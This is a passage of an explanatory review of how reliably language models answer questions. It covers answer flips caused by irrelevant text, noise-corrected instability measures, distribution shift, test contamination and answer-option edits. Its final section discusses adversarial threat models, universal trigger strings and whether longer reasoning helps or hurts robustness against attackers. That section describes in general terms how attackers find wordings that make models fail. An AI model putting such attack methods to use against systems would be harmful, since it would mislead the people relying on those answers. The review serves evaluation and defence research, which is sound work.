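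GPT-5.4 made mistakes on simple questions both with and without the made-up words. Asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9, it correctly answered 20 without the words but 19 with them. Asked which of several "vowels" lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, it chose Z, which isn't a vowel, without the words and correctly chose E with them.

Let sᵢ₀ be the probability that the model answers question i correctly with nothing in front, and sᵢⱼ the probability after string j. With M strings, the change for that question is

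Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

**Instability** is the average size of the change over all N questions, whichever direction it goes in:

INS = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

**Worst-tail degradation** is the average loss among the questions that lost most. Sort the changes from lowest to highest and let m be a tenth of N, rounded up. Then

WTD = −(1/m) (Δ₍₁₎ + Δ₍₂₎ + … + Δ₍ₘ₎)

In the 1,000-question example, suppose that each answer always comes out as the table shows. Forty questions have a change of −1, forty have a change of +1, and the other 920 have a change of 0. The average change is 0, and instability is 8 percent. The worst hundred questions consist of forty with a loss of 1 and sixty with no change, so worst-tail degradation is 40 percent.

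Δᵢ averages over the ten strings before INS takes the absolute value, so when half the strings help on a question and half hurt, the question can count as unchanged. Instability may therefore miss some of the effect of any single string.

### Correcting for noise

Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of a probability. A model that gets a question right half the time might score 12 out of 20 in one batch and 9 out of 20 in the next, a drop of 15 percentage points due only to chance. If every question were like this, instability would be about 13 percent and worst-tail degradation about 28 percent even if the made-up words had no effect. Worst-tail degradation is higher because it covers only the questions with the largest measured losses, which tend to be those with unlucky scores in the second batch.

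Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise from the 20 answers given to each question without irrelevant text in front. A program samples from those answers, with replacement, to build one simulated baseline and ten simulated batches that stand in for answers given with irrelevant text. All of them come from the same answers, so any difference between them is noise. The program computes both measures on the simulated data and repeats the procedure 1,000 times. The average is the noise floor, which Zhang and colleagues subtract from the measured value. The table gives results for three models on two of the benchmarks, in percent or percentage points, with instability shown after this subtraction.

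| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy, nothing in front | Average change | Instability | Worst tail, measured | Noise floor | Worst tail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 56.5 | 9.2 | 47.3 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 28.9 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
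| GPQA | GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 | 21.7 |
| GPQA | Mistral Large 3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 65.3 | 12.1 | 53.2 |

On MMLU-Pro, noise accounts for half of GPT-5.5's measured loss on its worst questions but only a sixth of Mistral's. Without a correction for noise, GPT-5.5 would look far less stable than it is. On GPQA, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded, have almost the same accuracy, and irrelevant text moves both averages by less than a point. But GPT-5.4 loses nearly twice as much as GPT-5.5 on its worst questions. Losses on Mistral's worst tenth of questions would alone lower its average accuracy by about 5 points, but the average fell by only 3 because accuracy rose on other questions.

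Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting an average noise floor is a rough correction. They also tried using half of the trials to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss, so that bad luck in the first half wouldn't inflate the measured loss. This gave a higher figure than subtraction for 31 of the 32 model-benchmark pairs (12.0 instead of 10.0 for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, for example). Subtraction therefore probably removes slightly too much, and the tails in the table are more likely understated than overstated.

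Low accuracy can also hide instability. GPT-4.1's instability on Humanity's Last Exam was only 1.0 percent, but its accuracy was 3.8 percent, so it had very few correct answers to lose.

### Which questions change, and when

The affected questions differ from model to model. On both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. The 10% of MMLU-Pro questions where one model lost the most accuracy overlapped with another model's worst 10% barely more than expected by chance. Noise alone doesn't explain this. When Zhang and colleagues split one model's trials in half, the correlation between the halves averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, so each model has its own fairly repeatable pattern. A developer therefore can't find one model's fragile questions by testing another model.

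The wording of a question also does little to predict whether its answer will change. Answers to questions that three judge models flagged as ambiguous were no more likely to change than other answers. GPT-5.4's uncertainty, measured by how mixed its original answers were, modestly predicted the size of the change (a rank correlation of 0.21) but not its direction. This fits the account by Dutta and colleagues, in which answers change most easily when the model was nearly undecided.

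As few as 10 tokens of made-up words caused some instability, and longer strings generally caused more. GPT-5.4's worst tail kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Which questions were affected also depended on the string's length. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. Testing with short prompts would reveal little about which answers fail in long ones. More natural irrelevant text had similar effects on GPT-5.4, and a chat history of unrelated questions and answers produced the highest instability of the four kinds of text tried.

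Reasoning helped far more here than it did for Claude Opus 4.5 with typos in Brittlebench. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its corrected worst tail from 19.7 to 6.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 percent on SimpleQA, where the difficulty is recalling a fact. For GPT-5.4, going from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures. Going from medium to high effort did not shrink the worst tail further, and some questions still got much worse.

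Training can raise accuracy and instability together. Zhang and colleagues tested copies of Olmo-3-7B saved at different points in its training and found that instability emerged during pretraining, as the model got better at MMLU. Part of this increase is unavoidable, since a model that is guessing has few right answers to lose. That explains less of the increase during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, because accuracy changed only modestly while instability rose substantially. Similarly, post-training raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 72.5 to 73.8 percent, while its worst tail grew from 13.7 to 21.3 percent. For these smaller models, Zhang and colleagues read the probability of the correct option directly instead of sampling answers, so sampling noise can't be the cause.

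### Whether a stable average shows reliability

The case for treating a stable average as a sign of reliability has three premises:

1. Irrelevant text barely changes the model's average accuracy.
2. If average accuracy barely changes, few individual answers change.
3. A model whose answers rarely change for irrelevant reasons is reliable.

Premise 1 is mostly true. In 21 of the 32 model-benchmark pairs, average accuracy moved by less than a point. One exception was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gained 8.5 points on GPQA from meaningless words.

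Premise 2 is the false one. Irrelevant text corrects some answers and spoils others, so average accuracy can stay nearly the same whether many answers change or none do. The premise would be true if irrelevant text could only do harm, because every change would then lower the average. Finding no statistically significant difference between two averages doesn't make the premise true, because that test also concerns only the net change.

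Average accuracy is the right measure of how often a model will be right on new questions like those in the test. A person with one new question doesn't know whether it is a fragile one, so their chance of getting a right answer is 80 percent with or without the irrelevant text. But average accuracy doesn't show whether an answer someone has already checked will stay the same if the prompt changes.

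Premise 3 depends on what "reliable" means. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat consistency as one part of reliability, alongside robustness, predictability and safety. They study agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools, and call an agent consistent if it behaves the same way when run repeatedly under identical conditions. This covers whether it succeeds, which actions it takes and in what order, and how much time and money it uses. For success, the score is

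C = (1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Take two agents that are both right 60 percent of the time. If one always succeeds at the same 60 percent of tasks, it scores 1. If the other succeeds at every task in three runs out of five, it scores 0.04. With only five runs per task, which is what Rabanser and colleagues used, chance inflates low scores: pure coin-tossing would average 0.2 instead of 0.

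Their separate measure for paraphrased instructions is accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the originals. Gains and losses can cancel in that ratio, as they do in the 1,000-question example.

### Consistent and wrong

An agent that fails every task scores a perfect 1 for consistency, so the score doesn't measure how well the agent performs. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer in all of 15 random samples and in its most probable reply. Across older Qwen and Llama models, larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

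Consistent errors also escape a common check, which is to sample several answers and distrust those that disagree. Tan and colleagues scored one such method on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With Llama-3.1-8B answering science questions, the method scored 0.88 at detecting errors that varied and 0.46 at detecting consistent ones.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) argue in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* that consistency and mistakes can increase together. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a given property, such as an example of a medical concept, and then to judge whether it had that property. Models whose judgments matched their own earlier outputs more often also reproduced more physician-confirmed clinical mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark scores. Other differences among the ten models could explain this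 correlation, and the test doesn't measure whether a model gives the same answer to two wordings of a question. The result still counts against choosing a medical model for its consistency alone.

Rabanser and colleagues see an advantage in consistent failures, because developers can identify the tasks where they occur and either fix the failures or keep the agent away from those tasks. This is compatible with what Tan and colleagues found, because a consistent error is easy to reproduce once someone knows the right answer but hard to notice when nobody does.

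### When flips matter in use

Inconsistent answers matter most when people in the same position should be treated the same. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline's AI agent gets the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice. Its overall accuracy might be acceptable, but a customer who was denied a refund could fairly complain if another with the same case got one.

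Changed answers also matter when someone tests a system in one setting and relies on it in another. A company might check 500 answers by hand and then add a long chat history to every prompt. Even if accuracy stays at 80 percent, some of the answers it approved may now be wrong, and it would have to recheck them to find out which. Recording right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes separately, alongside the changes from simply rerunning the original prompts, would show how much of the earlier checking still holds.

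The harm from a flip depends on how the answer is used. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can discard a bad one, but an agent that deletes a file because one answer changed may do damage that a later correct answer can't undo. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

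Flips do little harm in some uses. A retailer that wants to know what share of 10,000 reviews mention late delivery needs only the total, which stays accurate if errors in the two directions cancel. Brainstorming benefits from variety between runs.

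## Questions from a different population than the test set

Typos, paraphrases and made-up words all change an existing test question, so experimenters can compare a model's answers before and after the change. Many questions that people ask in practice aren't altered versions of a test question. For example, a hospital might test a model on licensing-exam questions and then use it in a kidney clinic, where staff ask about things the exam barely covers. To find out how much worse the model does in the clinic, the hospital has to compare its results on the two populations of questions.

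### Three ways a population can change

Let P be the distribution of questions and right answers in the test, and Q the distribution in use. The expected error of a model f under P is

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]

where x is a question, y is its right answer, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The cost of the distribution shift is R_Q(f) − R_P(f). A test that draws its questions from P estimates only R_P(f).

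The probability of a question together with its answer is P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x), and a shift can change either factor. P(x), the mix of questions, changes when kinds of question already in the test become more or less common. It also changes when new kinds appear, meaning questions that have almost no chance of appearing under the test distribution P but do appear under the new distribution Q. P(y | x) changes when the right answer to a question changes, for example because doctors revise a guideline or a city elects a new mayor.

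A change in the mix can lower accuracy even if the model handles every kind of question as well as before. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of common questions right and 60 percent of rare ones. If 80 percent of the questions are common, its accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 percent. If only 40 percent are common, it is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72 percent. To separate this effect from a real decline, split the difference in accuracy A into two sums over the groups g:

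A_Q − A_P = Σ [Q(g) − P(g)] a_P(g) + Σ Q(g) [a_Q(g) − a_P(g)]

Here P(g) and Q(g) are a group's share of the questions before and after the move, and a_P(g) and a_Q(g) are the model's accuracy on that group before and after. The first sum is the mix effect. If the model scored 66 percent after the move, 12 of the 18 lost points would come from the mix and 6 from lower accuracy within the groups.

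Scores broken down by group also show how much a change in the mix of questions could lower the overall score. On 793 questions from the Japanese National Medical Examination, *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, got 98.4 percent of easy questions right, 97.3 percent of moderate ones and 93.2 percent of difficult ones, or 97.2 percent overall. An exam with only questions like the difficult ones would lower the score by just 4 points, so a bigger drop on another exam would need an explanation other than the mix of difficulty levels.

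Reweighting doesn't help when the right answer changes. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) includes a question about which human chromosome is the smallest. Students used to be taught that it was chromosome 22, but sequencing has shown that chromosome 21 has fewer base pairs. Five models each answered in English and Turkish, and five of the ten answers were chromosome 22, which would have been correct under an old answer key.

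The old test contains no evidence about kinds of questions it doesn't include, so reweighting its results can't account for them. The hospital can reweight the kidney questions only because the exam has a few.

### What counts as new to a model

The hospital can compare its clinic's questions with the exam's. Comparing the clinic's questions with the model's training data is much harder, because that data is vast and the leading companies don't disclose it. Even full access wouldn't settle whether a question is new. The data might discuss a drug in one document and a rare disease in another without ever mentioning them together. Whether a question about treating that disease with that drug is new depends on which similarities count.

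Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, use perplexity as a substitute for access to the data. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to the model. For a text of N tokens u₁, …, u_N, it is

PPL = exp{ −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) }

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 100 if it gives every token 1/100. Text unlike the training data should have a high perplexity. Haller and colleagues checked this with OLMo, a model whose training data is public, and found a strong correlation between a statement's perplexity and how often its word sequences appear in the data.

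They then tested whether models still distinguish true statements from false ones when the wording is unusual. They added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged the word order, or translated the statements into French or Spanish. For each version, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true. They trained and tested each probe on the same kind of altered statement, so a low score suggests that the model's internal distinction between true and false has weakened, rather than just that a probe trained on normal text failed on altered text.

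With Llama-3.1-8B and simple factual statements, the probes scored at least 0.96 on the originals, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores fell as perplexity rose. The decline was about as fast on exam questions that the model had answered correctly, so a correct benchmark answer did not indicate a more robust internal distinction. Haller and colleagues conclude that models rely on superficial resemblance to their training data. The effect varied widely, though. The slope of the decline was −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the ten models, but −0.07, almost flat, for Gemma-3-4B. All ten are open models from 2025 or earlier.

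Translation barely raised perplexity but degraded the probes' performance more than typos did. Performance also wasn't consistently worse on subjects with higher perplexity. It held up fairly well on electrical engineering but fell sharply on US history, which had lower perplexity. Perplexity therefore seems better for detecting odd wording than for detecting an unfamiliar subject.

### How leaked questions imitate robustness

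Contamination means that test questions appear in a model's training data. A model that has memorised a question and its answer may also recognise misspelled or lightly reworded versions and give the same answer every time. The model then looks accurate, consistent and robust, even if it would fail a fresh question of the same kind. Contamination makes the measured error lower than R_P(f), so a model can do worse on fresh questions even when the population hasn't changed.

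Edits that change the right answer expose memorisation better than edits that preserve it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that after a small edit that alters a question's meaning, a model that reasons should change its answer, while one that recalls the original question may repeat the old answer. However, *ReverseMath* (2026) cites evidence that memorisation and real reasoning can coexist in a model, in which case final answers alone can't separate them.

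Training data may contain altered copies of test questions, which a search for exact copies would miss. *DVD* (2026) calls this variant contamination and gives the example of a competition problem with a new story and new names but the same mathematics. Detectors that rely on perplexity did poorly on such variants, since swapping a few tokens can substantially alter the probabilities the model assigns to the whole text.

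A model can also recognise a test item without knowing its answer. *PaperScorer* (2026) tested whether models could predict if a conference would accept a research paper, and checked whether GPT-5.5 had memorised the decisions. GPT-5.5 could continue the abstracts of many papers, and which ones it recognised closely tracked its training cutoff, but it did not recall whether they had been accepted. Checking only for familiar text would have overstated the problem of memorised answers.

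Researchers who can't inspect the training data test for memorisation by changing the numbers or conditions in known problems, replacing answer options, writing new questions, or using questions from another year, specialty or language. All of these changes can lower a score for reasons other than memorisation.

### New versions of old maths problems

In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in problems from the school arithmetic test GSM8K. The accuracy of models at the time fell by up to 15 percent on the new versions, and by up to 65 percent when the problems also included a clause that looked relevant but wasn't. Many readers took this as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

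Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, repeated that part of the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, and found a much smaller loss from new names and numbers. Across 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems, accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting fell from 97.9 to 96.6 percent, with eighteen answers going from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. Having the model write programs to do the arithmetic did not make it more robust. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points when it wrote one program and by 1.4 points when it worked through several steps of code.

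Some of these small losses may not be failures of reasoning. Many of the 1,000 pairs are variants of the same original, so one ambiguous problem can count several times. In one problem, a man with 40 cannoli buys 60 more and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could mean the 60 he bought or the 100 he now has. Both code-writing methods failed on 9 of the 11 changed versions of this problem, which could account for 9 of the 31 right answers that the single-program method lost. The losses could also be understated, because GSM-Symbolic is now public and newer models may have trained on its variants too.

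*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds a harder test from 279 of the most difficult problems in MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem. The original solution method still works on the simple edit but fails on the hard edit. Both versions change as few words as possible and have a different answer from the original.

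One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three people present in a specific order, and the first must be sitting next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. In 20 repeated trials, it got the problem right half the time, and 30 percent of its mistakes were of this kind.

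MATH has a training part, which developers may use to train models, and a test part. Comparing accuracy on the two helps separate memorisation from difficulty. The table gives accuracy in percent for five models from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Training part, original | Training part, simple edit | Test part, original | Test part, simple edit | All, original | All, hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
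| o1-mini | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 97.4 | 94.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.5 | 67.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8 | 57.3 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.3 | 26.1 | 36.6 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 5.7 |

MetaMath-13B showed the pattern expected from memorisation. It solved 32.3 percent of the original training problems but only 7.3 percent after simple edits, while its score on test problems barely changed. Nearly all its advantage on the training problems disappeared when the numbers changed. The reasoning model o1-mini did not show this pattern, and its overall score stayed about the same after simple edits.

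o1-mini scored almost 16 points lower on the hard edits, but that drop reflects both memorisation and added difficulty, because the new problems require more advanced methods. Huang and colleagues read 20 of its errors on hard edits of problems where it had solved an easier version. They attributed eight (40 percent) to memorisation, such as applying the old method without checking whether it still worked. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they attributed five of 20 (25 percent). The samples are small, so these estimates are rough.

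A simple model from educational testing shows why difficulty can look like fragility. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, use it to estimate how hard a maths problem is for language models. It gives the probability of a right answer as

Pr(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

where θ is the model's ability and d is the problem's difficulty. Suppose a rewrite raises d by 1. A model with θ − d = 2 goes from 88 to 73 percent, while a stronger model with θ − d = 4 goes from 98 to 95. The weaker model loses five times as many points, though the formula contains nothing about memory or sensitivity to wording.

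Li and colleagues trained a model to rewrite competition problems to be harder, and scores fell by an average of 21.73 percent across 26 models. They interpreted this as limited robustness. But the training rewarded difficulty, so even models that had memorised nothing would be expected to score lower. The two contests they rewrote also had only 40 and 30 problems.

The same ambiguity affects tests at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. For *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a team at Google DeepMind altered 400 olympiad problems by rewording them, renaming objects, changing numbers or adding distractions. Every model tested scored lower on the altered problems than on the originals. Human experts also graded the models' proofs for six unaltered problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and 18 newly written ones. Grok 4 (heavy)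 earned 76.2 percent of the points on the public problems and 11.1 percent on the new ones, and o3 had a similar gap, with 52.4 and 15.1 percent. Grok 4's gap looks like contamination, but OpenAI released o3 only weeks after the contest, so the public problems may simply have been easier for models. The strongest system, a version of Gemini Deep Think, scored 69.0 percent on the public problems and 61.1 percent on the new ones. All these models date from 2025 and have since been replaced.

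The gap has nearly closed on questions with new names and numbers, even for a small model like Haiku 4.5. The 2025 results do not establish how much of the gap on problems that require a new method was due to memorisation.

### Replacing the correct option

*None of the Others* (2025) proposed another kind of edit, for multiple-choice questions, as a general way to distinguish reasoning from memorisation. The edit replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", so a model can no longer succeed by recognising the text of the right answer.

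Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. A clinician confirmed that the new answer was correct for 68 of them. All six models lost accuracy on those 68, even with chain-of-thought prompting. The two reasoning models lost the least, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 93 to 84 percent and o3-mini from 96 to 79. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B lost between 26 and 38 points. Llama fell from 81 to 43 percent.

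The two versions probably don't require the same clinical reasoning, although Bedi and colleagues assume they do when they argue that a model that reasons should score the same on both. A model can choose "Reassurance" by judging it better than the other options, but to choose "None of the other answers" it has to decide that each remaining option is wrong, and exams often include options that are only second best. The clinician rejected 32 questions because the replacement did not produce a usable question.

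Removing the correct option also removes clues unrelated to memorisation. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the answer options of 400 legal questions without the questions. GPT-5.6 picked the right option 52 percent of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 23 percent, about what guessing would give. A model that uses such clues would lose accuracy when the correct option is removed, even if it had never seen the question.

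Models may also avoid "none" as an answer. As a control, *DialToM* (2026), a test of predicting how conversations continue, adds "None of the Above" to questions that still have a right answer. GPT-5 wrongly chose it in only 0 to 2 percent of these cases. When "None of the Above" was correct, GPT-5 chose it 62 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the type of conversation. Almost all its errors were failures to choose "none", which suggests that it either avoids that option or favours options that closely resemble the right one. Small models can show the opposite bias. In *LANTERN*, replacing the correct option caused the largest drops on three of four benchmarks but raised scores on MUSR, a set of reasoning problems about long stories, partly because models favoured "none" when there were only two or three options.

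Newer models haven't clearly closed this gap. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three medical question sets, including difficult real cases from American Medical Association journals. When "None of the Above" replaced the correct option in those cases, GPT-5.2 Chat chose it about half the time and GPT-4o about 30 percent of the time. Guo and colleagues call the difference between this rate and ordinary accuracy a "humility deficit" and report that it grows with model size.

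Those figures come from prompts that required a one-token answer, so the models could not rule out options in writing. Guo and colleagues also do not describe having a clinician check the altered questions. If a third of those questions had another defensible answer, as in the sample Bedi and colleagues checked, even an ideal model would choose "None of the Above" only about two-thirds of the time. The option's wording also mattered, as GPT-5.2's rate fell to 25 percent when the option read "I don't know". None of these studies tested a current model at full effort on checked questions, which would be a fair test of whether reasoning has narrowed the gap.

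### New questions, years, specialties and languages

Writing new questions avoids the leaks without changing the logic of the options. In February 2026, Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, all in their reasoning modes. Each model answered 50 genetics questions from a published review book and 50 unpublished questions that the researchers had written themselves. Accuracy was 98.4 percent on the published questions and 97.0 percent on the new ones. GPT-5.2 got every new question right.

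This is good evidence that memorised questions don't explain most of the models' success. It's weaker evidence about small effects, because the study counted any difference under 5 points as equivalent and the models made errors only 2.3 percent of the time. Of the 15 errors on new questions, compared with 8 on published ones, 5 were on a single calculation of carrier risk. The new questions cover the same textbook genetics as the published ones, so they test whether the models had memorised particular questions, but not how the models would do in an unfamiliar field.

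A later exam also tests models on new questions from a familiar syllabus. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* compares results on the 2020 to 2023 exams for laboratory technicians with results on the 2025 exam, which was held after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 fell from 93.9 to 91.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 92.5 to 90.7 percent. The new exam has only 200 questions, so these drops could be due to chance. A weaker model, Neva-22B, gained 7.9 points, so the exams may also differ in difficulty.

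A benchmark can also generate new questions on demand. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026), six leading models of late 2025 each wrote difficult medical questions, and a panel of the same models voted on which were valid. The six scored between 85.7 and 91.7 percent on the resulting 300 questions. A search for overlapping runs of ten tokens found no exact or near copies in public test sets, but this method could miss questions that had been thoroughly reworded. Questions that models write and approve may also favour subjects that models already know well.

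Exams in different specialties usually differ in difficulty as well as subject. GPT-5 scored 96.5 percent at high effort in *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering*, 87.6 percent in *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions* and 78.6 percent on the diabetes exam in *Comparative Performance of ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5*. These scores are not enough to conclude that GPT-5 knows more about eyes than about kidneys or diabetes. The older GPT-4o also scored lower on the kidney questions than on the eye questions (69.9 against 86.5 percent), so the kidney exam may just be harder. Testing specialists on both exams would help show how much of the gap is due to difficulty.

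Translation comes closer to a controlled comparison because it changes the language but keeps the questions the same. In the genetics study, accuracy was 98.0 percent in English and 97.4 percent in Turkish. Of 500 pairs of answers, 8 were right only in English and 5 only in Turkish. Haller and colleagues found that translation weakened the internal distinction between true and false statements in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The genetics study used newer and larger models, and the two studies also differed in languages and methods, so their results don't contradict each other. Still, a weaker internal distinction in one model is a poor basis for predicting that another will give wrong answers.

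## Questions written to make the model fail

Unlike whoever chose the kidney clinic's questions, an attacker picks questions because the model gets them wrong. If a model fails on one wording in ten, an ordinary user will hit that wording only occasionally, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how the model would do against an attacker, and tests with adversarial inputs often use a stricter score.

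### Robust accuracy

**Robust accuracy** is the share of questions that a system answers correctly under every permitted change. Let V(i) be the permitted versions of question i, and let c(v) be 1 if the system answers version v correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Over N questions,

average accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ mean of c(v) over V(i)

robust accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minimum of c(v) over V(i)

Suppose every question has ten versions, and the system gets 5 percent of the questions wrong in each version. Average accuracy is 95 percent. Robust accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly in all ten versions, depends on how much the failures overlap. If the same questions fail in every version, robust accuracy is also 95 percent. If the failures are independent, it is about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰). If no question fails more than once, the failures cover half the questions, and robust accuracy is 50 percent.

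Real failures seem fairly scattered. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) groups its prompts into families of four similar ones and runs each prompt six times. For each of the twelve best models, in 61 to 85 percent of the families where the model failed at all, it failed on only one prompt and got the other three right on all six runs. Different models often failed the same prompt, though. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. Zhang and colleagues found no such overlap when they put meaningless words before questions. The results may differ because similar prompts have different content, so one can be harder than the rest.

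Random variation between runs also lowers robust accuracy. A model with a 95 percent chance of answering each question correctly on any one run would get only about 60 percent of the questions right on all ten of ten runs, even without edits. A fair test therefore runs the unedited question as many times as there are edited versions and compares the two results.

### What a threat model has to state

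A threat model describes the attacker that a test assumes, and it must state what the attacker may change, what they know and how many attempts they get. Without these details, a robust accuracy of 60 percent means very little, because allowing more changes can lower the score but never raise it. The permitted changes must also preserve the right answer. This section covers attacks made through the question and the text sent with it, not through planted documents or a deceived checker.

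Knowing which words influence a model can make an attack on it much more effective. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) added phrases with no content to the questions given to an older question-answering system. When the attack could use any of four phrases containing words known to influence which operations the system chose, accuracy fell from 33.5 to 3.3 percent. Phrases built from words with little influence lowered it only to 27.1 percent.

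Attackers don't always need access to the system they are attacking. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) searched for short strings that would disrupt many different inputs. The search used reading systems whose internals were open, but the strings also worked to some degree on systems the paper treated as closed. Access to a model's reasoning can even reverse the effect of a defence. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that letting OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer made many attacks fail more often. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning made open models less robust if the attacker could read it.

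How much extra attempts help an attacker depends on how failures are distributed. If each new wording has an independent 5 percent chance of working, an attacker succeeds within ten attempts 40 percent of the time and within a hundred attempts 99 percent of the time. But if the model always fails on the same 5 percent of questions, rewording a question it gets right achieves nothing. A search that stops after a fixed number of attempts can miss a wording that works, so it may overstate robust accuracy.

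### False claims in health questions

In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested what happens when a health question comes with a false claim. They took 100 questions from each of three sets: research questions answered yes, no or maybe; questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam; and tweets to classify by stance on COVID-19 vaccines. In one version, a program put a similarly worded false health claim before each question, with a notice that evidence did not support the claim. In the other, everyday words replaced medical terms. The table gives accuracy in percent for four small models, all from 2025 or earlier.

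| Model | Clean | False claim added | Everyday words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.7 | 67.3 | 68.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.7 | 45.3 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0 | 54.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 66.0 | 58.0 | 66.0 |
| Average | 63.4 | 56.2 | 61.9 |

False claims lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and everyday wording lowered it by 1.4. Zhao and Yang report that 9 to 38 percent of answers changed when they added a false claim, although they also give a range of 5 to 11 percent for Llama across the three tasks. Qwen and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5 percent of their answers, but GPT-4.1-Nano lost more accuracy because more of its changes were from right to wrong.

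The evidence for each model is weaker. Zhao and Yang state that the confidence intervals with and without false claims don't overlap, but in their results this is true only of Mistral. Overlapping intervals don't rule out an effect, especially when both scores come from the same questions. The largest single loss, 19 points for Qwen, was on the tweets. A false claim about vaccines itself expresses a stance, so a model may have classified the claim together with the tweet instead of believing it.

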